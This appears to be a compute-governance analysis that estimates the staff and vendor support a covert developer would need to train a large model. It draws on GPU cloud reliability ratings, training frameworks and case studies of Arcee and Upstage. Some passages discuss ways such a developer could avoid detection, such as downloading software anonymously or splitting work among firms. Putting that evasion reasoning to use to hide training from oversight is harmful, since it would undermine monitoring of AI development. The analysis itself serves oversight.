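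For example, suppose a job runs on 4,096 GPUs at $4 an hour each and saves a checkpoint every hour, so a fault loses 30 minutes of work on average. A good vendor finds the fault in 15 minutes and has a hot spare, and the job takes 10 minutes to restart. In total, the job loses 55 minutes, which costs about $15,000. A poor vendor takes an hour to find the fault and another hour to replace the node, and its slower storage lengthens the restart to 15 minutes. The job then loses two and three-quarter hours, which costs about $45,000.

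At the Llama 3 failure rate, a job of this size would fail about 58 times in a month. If the job ran on a 5,184-GPU cluster, the failures would waste about 6 percent of the monthly rent with the good vendor and 18 percent with the poor one.

The published estimates for a cluster of this size are similar. Nanos and colleagues put the loss at 6.1 percent on a typical Gold-rated neocloud, 10.5 percent on one of the large general clouds and 20.9 percent on a typical Silver-rated neocloud. When they also count storage, support and engineers' time, they estimate that over three years the general cloud costs 10 percent more than the Gold-rated neocloud and the Silver-rated one costs 15 percent more, even when all three charge the same for a GPU.

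These figures are modelled, not measured. The inputs draw on tests and customer interviews, but Nanos and colleagues were still asking customers for real failure records when they published. They also exaggerate the vendor's effect by assuming that the Gold-rated cloud's customer uses fault-tolerant software that keeps the job running through a failure, while the Silver-rated cloud's customer restarts from checkpoints. A capable customer could install such software on either cloud, although some of it requires a paid licence.

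Failures also waste less work when jobs are small. In a second example, a research group runs many jobs of about 64 GPUs each on a cluster of 2,048. One failure stops only a small part of the work, and the estimated loss is below 1 percent with every kind of vendor. A covert developer could therefore run its experiments on a cheap, unreliable cloud without losing much, but it would lose more in the final training run.

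### How uneven the market is

The estimates above use averages for each rating, but individual vendors vary far more. For ClusterMAX 2.0 in November 2025, Nanos and colleagues reviewed 84 of the 209 providers they tracked and interviewed more than 140 customers. They judged providers on security, ease of setting up and expanding a cluster, scheduling software, storage, networking, reliability, monitoring, price, partnerships and availability. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* lists one Platinum provider, CoreWeave, then 5 Gold, 12 Silver and 19 Bronze. The other 47 or so either failed to meet a basic requirement or had nothing SemiAnalysis could test.

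Some of the faults were basic. A few providers first tried installing Slurm about a week before they handed over a cluster. On five providers' Slurm clusters, testers could log in and list the nodes but do almost nothing else, because the login machine had no text editor or Python and they lacked permission to install them. Installing PyTorch, the standard software library for AI, took about 3 seconds on the best clouds and 41 seconds on one Bronze-rated cloud. Nanos and colleagues treat slow installation as a sign of deeper network or storage problems.

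Several smaller providers used internet addresses belonging to Oracle, CoreWeave or AWS, which suggests that they were reselling another company's machines. If so, their customers would have an extra company between themselves and the engineers who could fix a fault.

The missing features are often the ones that would replace an operator. Nanos and colleagues found that Silver-rated neoclouds did not usually set up monitoring dashboards and health checks by default. SemiAnalysis advised Vultr, a Silver-rated neocloud, to develop both. Customers of such clouds buy a managed cluster but still need someone to notice when a node fails.

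SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.1*, a small update in April 2026, added four newly tested providers to the Bronze tier and did not retest the others. Ori, a newly tested cloud with sites in London and Dallas, raised no alarm and replaced no node in the 18 hours after a simulated hardware failure. Misconfigured network settings at Ori and at FPT Smart Cloud in Vietnam also let the testers see other customers' connections.

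SemiAnalysis published version 3.0 of its GPU cloud ratings in September 2026. Nanos and colleagues now track 323 providers and cover 77 in detail, but only 19 received a rating of Bronze or higher, compared with 37 in version 2.0. The requirements rose, so the drop does not necessarily mean that services got worse. Nebius joined CoreWeave in the Platinum tier, and Google joined Oracle in the Gold tier. Microsoft's Azure fell from Gold to Silver and Crusoe from Gold to Bronze, so a provider chosen on one year's ratings could look like a poor choice the next.

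Even the best vendors recover slowly from some faults. *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave* (Scott, 2026) describes a test for version 3.0 in which a Nebius rack detected a deliberate fault at once and restored the affected server without human help, but the recovery took 8 hours and 40 minutes. Other racks of the same type needed people to intervene. Such a slow automatic recovery saves the vendor's staff some work, but the customer would still need a spare server to keep its job running.

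SemiAnalysis has commercial ties to the industry it rates, selling GPU price data, cloud cost models and consulting. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) states that no payment from clients depends on the ratings. Scott reports that Dylan Patel, the firm's founder, has disclosed a personal investment in Fluidstack. Fluidstack received a Gold rating in version 2.0 and moved to "Unavailable" in version 3.0.

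Each test for version 2.0 lasted about five days, which is too short to measure reliability over a long run. Providers also received the criteria in advance, and some created or changed services to meet them.

For these reasons, the difference between a Gold and a Silver rating deserves some caution. The finding that many vendors make basic mistakes is more reliable, because another customer could easily check it. It also has some independent support from Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, who said he had found only one neocloud that separated its customers from one another well enough for him to consider using it, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*.

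A covert developer that wanted to avoid hiring operators would therefore have fairly few suitable vendors. An obscure provider might ask fewer questions, but it would probably leave more of the operations work to the developer.

### Training APIs

One training API is Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer of OpenAI, helped to found the company, which launched Tinker in October 2025. The customer writes an ordinary Python program, which can run on a laptop, and the program sends instructions to Thinking Machines' GPUs. Four calls do most of the work:

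- `forward_backward` sends a batch of examples. The vendor's GPUs run them through the model, measure the error and work out the corrections.
- `optim_step` applies those corrections.
- `sample` generates text from the model in its current state, either to test it or to produce material for further training.
- `save_state` stores the progress so that training can resume later.

A basic training program repeats the first two calls until it runs out of data. Thinking Machines assigns the GPUs, splits the model across them and recovers from hardware failures. The customer still chooses the examples, the measure of error and the learning rate, and judges whether the model is improving.

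Tinker does not change the original model. It uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small set of additional numbers called an adapter. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix W that it adapts, LoRA adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + B × A

W stays fixed and training changes only A and B. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it contains about 67 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B is 8,192 by 32 and A is 32 by 8,192, so together they contain about 524,000 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many as W. Because the original model doesn't change, many customers can share one copy of it on the same GPUs, each with a separate adapter. This makes the service cheaper for a customer than renting enough GPUs to hold a large model on their own.

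At launch, customers could choose among open models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, including one with 235 billion parameters. In December 2025, Thinking Machines added Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Customers can download their adapters and use them elsewhere with the same open model, but they have to start from a model on the vendor's list and cannot submit their own design. Thinking Machines at first admitted customers from a waiting list, which let it select them, but in December 2025 it replaced the list with general sign-up.

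Together AI, which also rents out GPUs, offers a simpler training service. The customer uploads a file of examples, picks an open model and a few settings, and receives a trained model. Together writes and runs the whole training program, so the customer needs less programming skill than with Tinker but cannot control each step. For some models, the service can also train all the parameters instead of an adapter.

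Both services are far better suited to further training of an existing model than to training one from scratch. With LoRA, this is because a new model starts with random numbers in W. An adapter of rank 32 leaves the effect of W unchanged in at least 8,160 of its 8,192 dimensions, so most of the model would remain random however long the training lasted. The same adapter can be enough to teach a new task or style to a model that already handles language well.

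Training from scratch also needs far more computation than further training. Trinity Large's developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens, while a small group would consider further training on 10 billion tokens a substantial project. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1,700 times as much computation as training it on 10 billion. A customer training at the larger scale needs many GPUs for weeks and gains little from sharing a base model with others.

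A group that only wanted to adapt an open model could therefore manage with almost no infrastructure team. A covert developer that wanted to build a new, more powerful model would still need a cluster, or a company willing to help run the training, as Prime Intellect did for the American developer Arcee.

### Contract size, prepayment and minimum terms

Renting a cluster for a large training run usually requires committing to a fixed term. Nanos and colleagues list terms of one, three and six months and one, two and three years. Short terms are probably harder to get when demand is high, and by September 2026 Nanos and colleagues wrote that GPU supply had "gone to zero".

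Nanos and colleagues use an August 2025 price of $2.40 an hour for each B200 GPU rented from a neocloud. At that price, 2,048 GPUs would cost about $3.5 million for a month or $43 million for a year, though prices had risen by April 2026. If the vendor insisted on a one-year contract, a developer with a two-month training run would pay for six times as much computing as the run required, though it could use the rest for experiments. Under a shorter contract, setting up the cluster takes up a larger share of the rental. Several weeks of network tuning could use up much of a three-month term, compared with very little of a three-year one.

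Vendors also ask many customers to pay in advance. More than 90 percent of the contract value that Nebius signed in the third quarter of 2026 included some prepayment, according to Scott. CoreWeave's chief executive said in November 2026 that the company expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over the next three months, as Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs IREN vs NBIS* reports.

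Neither figure shows what share of the price a customer has to pay upfront, and very large contracts may account for most of both. Nebius has a five-year, $12 billion contract with Meta, and IREN, another neocloud, has a five-year, $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft. A covert developer would need a much smaller cluster, but if it rented through a new company with no credit history, a vendor would have good reason to demand a larger share upfront than from Meta or Microsoft.

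## What open-source training software takes over

A developer that rents GPUs, whether as bare metal or as a managed cluster, still has to supply the training software. It can download most of this software for free in open-source frameworks such as Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed or TorchTitan, which split the work across many GPUs. The developer then does not have to hire people to write such software, but it still needs someone to choose the settings, find out why a run is slow and fix the code when it fails.

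### Why one GPU is not enough

Training a model takes far more memory than storing it. Large runs commonly use mixed precision, in which the GPU does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers but keeps a more exact 32-bit copy of the model. They also commonly use Adam, a method that adjusts the size of each correction to the recent history of that parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) counts 16 bytes per parameter for this combination:

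- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the raw correction from the backward pass
- 4 bytes for the exact copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps, one of the gradient and one of its square

Solar Open, the model that Upstage trained on the Korean cluster in 2025, has 102 billion parameters, so it needs about 1.6 terabytes of memory. A B200 GPU has 192 gigabytes, so even a node of eight, with 1,536 gigabytes, falls just short.

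The 16-byte figure is a convention, and frameworks differ. NVIDIA's report *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses 4 bytes for each gradient. By that count, Llama 3 405B needs about 7.3 terabytes. It needs another 5.6 terabytes for activations, the intermediate results that GPUs keep from the forward pass for the backward pass.

A framework can discard most activations and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) estimated that this would cut the memory for a 1.5-billion-parameter model's activations from 60 to 8 gigabytes, while adding about a third more computation. The parameters, the gradients and the optimizer's running averages still take up memory, so the framework has to spread them over many GPUs.

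### Five ways to split the work

**Data parallelism** gives every GPU a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. At each step, the GPUs average their gradients, so the copies stay identical. This is the simplest method, but in its basic form it requires the model to fit on one GPU.

**Tensor parallelism** splits the large matrices inside each layer across GPUs. With four GPUs, each holds a quarter of a matrix and computes part of the result. The GPUs then have to combine their parts within every layer, which takes so much communication that engineers usually use this method only within one node, where the links are fast.

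**Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of GPUs some of the model's layers. The batch passes through the groups in small pieces called micro-batches. Later groups are idle at the start of the batch and earlier groups at the end. With p groups and m micro-batches in a simple schedule, each group is idle for a fraction (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time. With 8 groups and 56 micro-batches, that is 7/63, or about 11 percent. The groups exchange little data, so the method suits the slower links between nodes.

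**Context parallelism** splits a long text into sections, one per GPU. The GPUs need to communicate only for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. Yan and colleagues recommend it for texts of about 8,000 tokens or more, and find that its overhead usually outweighs its benefit below 4,000.

**Expert parallelism** splits the experts in a mixture-of-experts model across GPUs. The model's router chooses experts for each token, and the framework sends the token to the GPUs that hold them and brings back the results. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 685 billion parameters, has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and sends every token to eight of them. Yan and colleagues estimate that without special measures, this traffic can take up to 60 percent of the training time.

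A large training run combines several methods of parallelism, which can conflict. In one of NVIDIA's examples, 256 GPUs process the attention layers with 4-way tensor, 2-way context, 8-way data and 4-way pipeline parallelism (4 × 2 × 8 × 4 = 256). Older frameworks formed each expert group from GPUs within one data-parallel group, so they could spread the experts over at most 8 GPUs. Megatron Core arranges the expert layers separately and can spread them over 64. A developer gets this technique by downloading the software, but the developer's staff have to understand the five methods, including expert parallelism, well enough to choose the degree of each.

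### ZeRO and Megatron-LM

Current frameworks build on two projects from 2019. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM brought tensor parallelism to language models and trained one with 8.3 billion parameters, then a very large model. Its weakness was the link between nodes. When Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft used it to run a 40-billion-parameter model across two nodes, each GPU reached less than 5 percent of its maximum speed. They were presenting a rival method, so they had a reason to pick a hard case, but in 2026 NVIDIA itself still advised keeping tensor parallelism on the fast NVLink connections.

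Microsoft released its method, ZeRO, as part of DeepSpeed. ZeRO removes the redundant copies that data parallelism creates. If 64 GPUs each hold the same 16 bytes per parameter, 63 of the copies are redundant. ZeRO divides these bytes among the GPUs in three stages. The table gives the memory each GPU needs, before activations, for the example in the ZeRO paper and for a model the size of Solar Open. In the table, P is the number of parameters and n is the number of GPUs.

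| Stage | What the GPUs divide among themselves | Bytes per GPU | 7.5 billion parameters, 64 GPUs | 102 billion parameters, 480 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 16P | 120 GB | 1,632 GB |
| 1 | Exact copy and Adam's averages | 4P + 12P/n | 31.4 GB | 411 GB |
| 2 | Gradients as well | 2P + 14P/n | 16.6 GB | 207 GB |
| 3 | Parameters as well | 16P/n | 1.9 GB | 3.4 GB |

The larger model fits on B200 GPUs only at stage 3, unless the developer also splits it in another way. Stages 1 and 2 move no more data between GPUs than ordinary data parallelism. Stage 3 moves 1.5 times as much, because each GPU collects a layer's parameters just before using them and then discards them, in both the forward and backward passes.

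ZeRO also reduced the skill needed to train large models. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that PyTorch's ordinary data parallelism ran out of memory at 1.4 billion parameters. With ZeRO's first two stages and some further memory savings, researchers could train models of up to 13 billion parameters without tensor or pipeline parallelism, which often required rewriting the model.

### The main frameworks today

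PyTorch now includes its own counterpart to stage 3, Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP). TorchTitan is a pretraining program built around FSDP. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Upstage's Solar Team, 2026) compared several frameworks for a mixture-of-experts model with about 100 billion parameters.

| Framework | Who maintains it | Main features | Upstage's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, the current library within Megatron-LM | NVIDIA | All five kinds of parallelism; 8-bit and 4-bit training | High potential, but unstable speed and code that was hard to debug |
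| DeepSpeed | Began at Microsoft; joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2025 | The three ZeRO stages | Stable but relatively slow |
| FSDP | PyTorch project | Divides parameters, gradients and Adam's averages among GPUs | Used through TorchTitan; slowed down at 60 nodes |
| TorchTitan | PyTorch project | Pretraining with FSDP and, where needed, tensor and expert parallelism | Over 50 percent faster than DeepSpeed, with less memory; Upstage chose it |

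The comparison covers one model on one cluster in 2025, and later versions may perform differently. Even so, Upstage's reason for rejecting Megatron is relevant to a small team. The framework had "high potential", but Upstage's engineers found the code too large and complex to work with. They also found that tensor and expert parallelism did not improve on FSDP alone, so they could leave out much of the complexity. Arcee also used TorchTitan, for Trinity Large.

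NVIDIA has published speeds for Megatron Core on its recent chips. The GB200 and GB300, which come in 72-GPU racks, are newer than the H100.

| Model | GPUs | Number format | Trillion operations per second per GPU | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 368 | 1,412 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 1,048 | 4,020 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB300 | 8-bit | 1,233 | 4,730 |
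| Qwen3-235B | 256 H100 | 16-bit | 320 | 2,132 |
| Qwen3-235B | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 750 | 5,100 |

These speeds are probably close to the best a developer could expect. NVIDIA's own engineers tuned the runs, and they forced the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts, which real training does not do. Even so, the H100 speeds are lower than the 400 trillion operations a second assumed in the earlier estimate of 38 days for Trinity Large on 1,000 GPUs. By the 6 × N × D rule, 1,412 tokens a second on a model with 37 billion active parameters is 313 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the Trinity Large run would take 49 days.

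The report on Megatron Core lists 45 people, 23 of them as core contributors. Few developers could afford to hire so many specialists for one layer of the work, and a covert developer would also have to trust them all. NVIDIA pays for the work because it sells the chips, so it is likely to keep supplying free software as long as developers train on its hardware.

Megatron Core can load a checkpoint into a different arrangement of GPUs from the one that saved it, for example with experts spread over eight GPUs instead of four. Older checkpoints worked only with the original arrangement unless someone converted the files. This feature could be especially useful to a covert developer because it makes it easier to continue a run after losing nodes and to move a half-finished run to another vendor's cluster of a different size.

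### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Several free frameworks, including veRL, Slime and NVIDIA's NeMo RL, organise this process. According to Yan and colleagues, all three can use Megatron Core for the training itself.

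The infrastructure is more complicated than for pretraining because two programs usually share the same GPUs. One generates the answers and the other trains the model, and each has to clear its data from memory when the other takes over. After every training step, the framework has to pass the new parameters to the program that generates answers. The work is also hard to divide evenly because the answers vary greatly in length. The longest may have 128,000 tokens or more, while the average is often a quarter to half of the maximum.

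The programs used for generation and training calculate slightly different probabilities from identical parameters, because each uses its own optimised code. In a mixture of experts, they may send the same token to different experts, which can make training unstable. Megatron Core can now record the choice of experts during generation and reuse it during training. An outside contributor wrote this feature, and every user of the software gets it for free.

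Upstage still wrote its own reinforcement learning system, SnapPO, which splits generating, scoring and training into independent processes that store their results for one another. Its Solar Team wanted to train for several goals at once, including reasoning and safety, and argued that systems that tie these processes together need expensive retuning for each goal. A developer with simpler aims might manage with an existing framework.

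### Skill in written form

Public manuals cover some of what an experienced engineer would know. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, published two free book-length guides in 2025. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* explains how to scale training from one GPU to many, and *The Smol Training Playbook* describes the decisions involved in training a small language model. Imbue's scripts and Meta's OPT-175B logbook serve a similar purpose for the lower layers of the stack.

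NVIDIA's manual for Megatron Core gives a three-step tuning procedure. The engineer first finds an arrangement that fits in memory. Next, they reduce communication by splitting the model as little as possible, keeping tensor and expert parallelism on NVLink and using pipeline parallelism between nodes. They then measure where the time goes to find the bottleneck and apply the remedy the manual lists for it. Each remedy may use up memory or expose another bottleneck, so the engineer usually has to repeat the procedure.

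Developers can do part of this planning without a cluster. Megatron Core can simulate a distributed run on a single GPU, and NVIDIA offers a web tool that estimates memory use, so they could rule out many bad settings before paying for thousands of GPUs. But a single-GPU simulation cannot reveal faults that depend on real traffic, such as the storage bottleneck that *From Detection to Recovery* describes on 60 nodes.

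Recipes also depend on the hardware. When NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, groups of 64 GPUs had to exchange tokens across eight nodes, which would have taken nearly half of each step with the standard method. The engineers used faster communication software and scheduled the exchanges to overlap with computation. On GB200 racks, the same exchanges stayed on NVLink, and the limit was how quickly the CPUs could issue instructions to the GPUs. Someone following the H100 recipe on a GB200 rack would have worked on communication, which was no longer the bottleneck. A capable programmer can learn from a manual how to look for the bottleneck, but still has to interpret the measurements.

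### What Upstage still had to fix

Upstage's experience shows how much work remains after a developer has chosen good free software. Its team had 480 B200 GPUs for training and about three months to process 19.7 trillion tokens. Initially, each GPU processed 4,000 tokens a second. At that speed, the run would have taken 119 days. The engineers eventually reached 7,200, which would take 66 days without interruptions. (The *Solar Open Technical Report* does not define its unit of speed, but only a figure per GPU fits the schedule.)

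Adding nodes caused one of the largest losses. On 16 nodes, FSDP processed 5,500 tokens a second per GPU, but on 60 nodes only 4,267. The cluster was 3.75 times as large but its total output was only 2.9 times as high, because all 480 GPUs had to exchange gradients over the slower links between nodes. The engineers switched to a hybrid form of FSDP, which TorchTitan already offered. They divided the cluster into six groups of 10 nodes, each with its own complete copy of the model. Most exchanges then stayed within a group, and the groups only had to average their gradients with one another. Speed rose to 5,400 tokens a second per GPU. By the 16-byte rule, the change raised the memory needed per GPU from 3.4 to about 20 gigabytes, which a B200 can easily spare. Someone still had to recognise the cause and know that the hybrid option existed.

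The Solar Team traces the eight-hour start-up on 60 nodes to the training code. Every worker process loaded the whole dataset before selecting its own share, so hundreds of processes competed for the same files. The engineers fixed this by making each process open only the files it needed.

Other faults were harder to notice because the run continued and no error message pointed to them. The code switched to 32-bit numbers for one calculation in the router and never switched back, so later calculations ran in the slower format. Correcting this made training 13.7 percent faster. TorchTitan also rearranged data for expert parallelism even when the user had turned expert parallelism off. Skipping this step increased speed by 14.5 percent. The individual percentages are approximate, since together they would give a final speed of about 8,000 instead of 7,200. A less experienced team might have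 accepted the lower speed and paid for several more weeks of computing.

The remaining problems came from using a new chip. Triton, a tool that turns Python code into programs for GPUs, did not yet support the cluster's version of NVIDIA's software, so the engineers patched Triton themselves. They also had to change the attention code before PyTorch could compile the model. The gradients became unstable when one operation handled too many tokens at once, so the engineers limited the number.

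PyTorch's developers have since fixed the compilation and gradient problems, as well as the unnecessary rearranging in TorchTitan. A covert developer that started a year later on the same chips would therefore not have to repeat some of Upstage's work. It could also reduce its need for expert programmers by choosing an older chip with well-tested software, but it would then need more GPUs or more time.

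Upstage's final speed leaves some room for improvement. By the 6 × N × D rule, 7,200 tokens a second on 12 billion active parameters is 518 trillion operations a second. By the same rule, NVIDIA's tests of DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s reached between 730 and 890 trillion, depending on the number format. The models and networks differ, so the gap doesn't measure skill alone, but it suggests that a competent team using free software on new hardware might get roughly 60 to 70 percent of the speed the manufacturer's specialists achieve.

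### Failures that users report

Less experienced users often have trouble getting the software to run at all. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 705 confirmed failures that users of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They selected these from 5,302 posts made before late April 2025, using a keyword search and two rounds of reading. The program crashed in 61 percent of the failures, and in 34 percent it ran but produced bad results.

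About 45 percent of the failures came from the user's computing environment, usually because two pieces of software were incompatible. Another 25 percent came from wrong settings or incorrect use. Defects in the code of the models and related software caused only 14 percent. So free software still leaves users much of the work of getting the components to run together, and that work is a large part of what a managed cluster or training API provides.

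However, the study is weak evidence about large training runs. Yu and colleagues excluded pretraining, and of the 705 failures, 555 occurred while people were running a finished model and 150 while they were fine-tuning one. Wrong settings were the main cause of the fine-tuning failures, and users often struggled to configure DeepSpeed or FSDP for several GPUs. Many of the people who posted were probably also less experienced than a team that rents hundreds of GPUs.

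The sample also has few posts about slow programs, the kind of problem that took Upstage the most time. They made up only 16 of the 705 posts, about 2 percent. People readily report a crash, but they may not know that a working program should run almost twice as fast.

### Software without a customer record

Free software, unlike a rented service, creates no customer record. A developer can download TorchTitan or Megatron Core without signing a contract, paying or giving its name. GitHub can log the download, but a covert developer would look the same in the log as the many students and companies that copy the same code. The developer can then pass the software on by disk and run it without further contact with the people who wrote it. A customer of a training API, by contrast, gives the vendor its payment details, data and a record of every job.

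This advantage is smaller when the developer needs help. The Solar Team concluded that using new hardware early requires "close coordination with framework maintainers", who need to know what the user is running. Yu and colleagues built their whole dataset from public posts, many of which included logs and screenshots. A covert developer could remove identifying details before posting, but a question about a fault that appears only on hundreds of GPUs would still reveal that someone was training at that scale. To avoid this, the developer would need programmers who could find and repair such faults on their own.

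## How many people small developers have needed

Small companies have trained large models with few infrastructure staff of their own, but engineers at other companies did much of the work. The most complete recent example is Trinity Large, the 400-billion-parameter model that the American company Arcee released in January 2026. Arcee had about 30 employees, and a partner company, Prime Intellect, ran the clusters.

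### Arcee's six-month project

Arcee started in 2023 by adapting other developers' open models for business customers. Its chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told the AI research newsletter Interconnects that 64 H100 GPUs had been enough for that work. In July 2025 Arcee released the first model it had trained from scratch, which had 4.5 billion parameters. It then decided to train one almost 90 times as large.

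Thirteen people at Arcee worked on the new models every day. The company gave up most of its customer work because the same researchers would have had to do it. The team spent about two months choosing a design and trained two smaller models as practice. Trinity Nano took a little over 30 days and Trinity Mini about 45, on up to 512 H200 GPUs. Atkins told VentureBeat that pretraining Trinity Large then took 33 days on 2,048 NVIDIA B300 GPUs. He estimated that it would have taken two to three months on the previous generation of chips.

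Arcee says the whole effort cost $20 million, covering computing, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models. VentureBeat attributes the same sum to the 33-day run alone, but a rough calculation supports Arcee's version. The run used 1.6 million GPU-hours, which would cost $6.5 million at an assumed $4 an hour. Nano and Mini would add at most $2.3 million at an assumed $2.50 an hour.

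Salaries were probably a modest part of the total. If each of the 30 employees cost $250,000 a year, six months of salaries came to $3.75 million. At that rate, five extra infrastructure engineers would have added about $600,000, or 3 percent of the budget. Outsourcing their work saves little money. The larger benefit is that the developer does not have to recruit people with rare skills. A covert developer would also have fewer employees to trust.

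### Failures on a new chip

Arcee's training run was among the first large ones on B300 GPUs. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes intermittent GPU failures with recurring XID errors, which firmware updates gradually reduced. The operators kept spare nodes ready and shortened restarts by speeding up data loading and using fast shared storage. Software raised an alarm if no training step finished within three minutes. Steps took about 20 seconds on average, so the alarm came after eight or nine missed steps, and someone then had to intervene.

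Sirovatka and colleagues do not report how many failures occurred. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a run on 2,048 GPUs would stop about 32 times in 33 days, and a new chip would probably fail more often. Atkins also recalled that the data centre took the cluster offline on a couple of days to fix bugs.

The software also caused problems. Early experimental versions of PyTorch 2.10 did not fully support the B300, while later ones ran more slowly on it. PyTorch's developers publish an experimental version every night, so the engineers used binary search to find a good one, repeatedly testing the middle version and discarding the half that could not contain it. Six tests are enough to search about 60 versions this way. The search is simple, but someone first had to notice that the GPUs were slower than they should be. Later in the run, the engineers moved to an early version of PyTorch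 2.11 and gained about 5 percent in speed.

Other problems had nothing to do with the hardware, so a vendor that only replaced nodes could not have solved them. Atkins said that in the first ten days, training would begin well and then collapse after about a trillion tokens, as the model stopped dividing its work sensibly among its 256 experts. The usual remedy gives each expert a score that affects how likely the model is to choose it, and raises or lowers that score by a fixed amount at every step. Arcee and its partners suspected that these fixed adjustments kept overshooting and never settled, so they switched to adjustments that shrink as the load evens out, and smoothed them over time. The final run had no sudden jumps in error.

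The team also accepted fairly slow training. Trinity Large needed about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so over 33 days each GPU averaged roughly 227 trillion operations a second. Upstage eventually reached 518 trillion for Solar Open on the older B200. The comparison is unfair to Arcee in some ways, because Trinity Large uses a smaller fraction of its parameters for each token, which makes it harder to run efficiently, and its average may include stoppages, whereas Upstage's figure does not. Arcee also avoided the faster 8-bit arithmetic that Upstage partly used, because it was already trying many new things at once. Still, Atkins admitted the team knew it was not getting the most out of the chips. A developer short of specialists can rent more GPUs instead of tuning its software, though a covert developer would then have a larger cluster to hide.

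### Whose engineers did the work

The technical report on Trinity Large lists 23 individual authors. Sixteen worked for Arcee and seven, including the first two and the last, worked for Prime Intellect. Authorship is a poor measure of working time, and the report does not list each person's tasks. But a company that had only supplied machines would probably not have the first two authors. The project also used a modified version of TorchTitan, so someone had to work on the training framework as well as the nodes.

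An NVIDIA customer story describes Prime Intellect only as Arcee's partner for AI computing, and doesn't mention how closely Prime Intellect's engineers worked on the model.

Arcee also outsourced much of the data work. A third company, DatologyAI, chose and prepared the training data and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly by rewriting web pages. Atkins called the partnership "almost an extension of our own research team". Nathan Lambert, who interviewed him, said another developer could download the best open dataset instead, though he expected the results to be somewhat worse.

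Arcee's figure of 13 daily workers therefore understates how many people the project needed. At least 23 people contributed enough to become authors, in addition to DatologyAI's team and the data centre's staff. A covert developer that copied this arrangement would have few employees, but many outsiders would know its model's size, design and progress in detail.

Prime Intellect could offer this help partly because it trains models itself. *INTELLECT-3* (Prime Intellect Team, 2025) describes a model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. The company started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and improved it with worked examples and reinforcement learning on up to 512 H200s. It then released the model, its reinforcement learning framework and the complete training recipe.

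INTELLECT-3 has 22 authors, including all seven of Prime Intellect's authors on Trinity Large. The INTELLECT-3 report appeared in December 2025, a month before Arcee released Trinity Large, so these seven people probably divided their time between the projects. A vendor like Prime Intellect can keep specialists whom one small customer could not keep busy all year. Its engineers would also understand what a customer was training much better than technicians who replace failed nodes.

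### Solar Open's five organisations

Upstage's Solar Open is a useful comparison because it needed a similar amount of computation, about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Upstage left most of the operating work to four other companies, but its own engineers chose and tuned the training framework, so it kept more of the software work in-house than Arcee seems to have.

Lablup lists 14 people, including one intern, who helped develop and operate its scheduling platform and the cluster's infrastructure. Many of them were building a product that other customers also use, so the run did not need 14 full-time staff from Lablup. But without such a product, Upstage would have had to assemble and maintain more of the system itself.

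The cluster didn't need constant attention. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that jobs on 60 nodes occupied it for about 97 percent of the period Lablup analysed, and that the longest session ran for more than nine days. Although five organisations were involved, Lablup attributes the longest recovery delays to failures at night or on weekends.

The Korean government supported the run through its Sovereign AI Project, so the companies had no reason to hide it from one another and could pool their readings. A covert developer could split the work among the same number of firms so that none of them saw the whole, but it would then struggle to fix faults like the storage bottleneck.

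### Small teams in 2024

In 2024, Imbue and Reka's Yi Tay described the same work at a time when services were less mature. Imbue used twice as many GPUs as Arcee later did. Its engineers did much of the testing and repair themselves and wrote their own health checks. Tay found that the quality of Reka's rented clusters varied greatly between providers.

By 2026 Arcee could have a partner run its clusters, and free frameworks had improved. Small developers therefore probably needed fewer infrastructure staff, but the published cases don't show how many fewer. All of them come from companies that succeeded and chose to write about it. A small team that rented a poor cluster and ran out of money would be unlikely to publish a technical report, so these accounts probably make the work look easier than it usually is.

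### Covering nights and weekends

A week has 168 hours, so covering one seat day and night with people who work 40 hours a week takes:

168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people

If each person works 46 weeks a year after holidays and sickness, the number of operators needed rises to 4.7, or five in practice. A vendor can spread this cost across customers. If one operator at a time watches clusters for ten customers, each customer pays for about half a person. A developer with a single cluster would pay for all five, although the operator on duty might have nothing to do on most nights.

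Most small developers would instead put engineers on call, so that an alarm wakes whoever is on duty. How well this works depends on how many failures the software can recover from without an engineer. At the Llama 3 rate, 2,000 GPUs would have about 6.7 interruptions a week, about five of them outside a 40-hour working week. That many calls would soon exhaust a small team. If the software recovers from 80 percent of failures, the team would get only about one call a week outside working hours.

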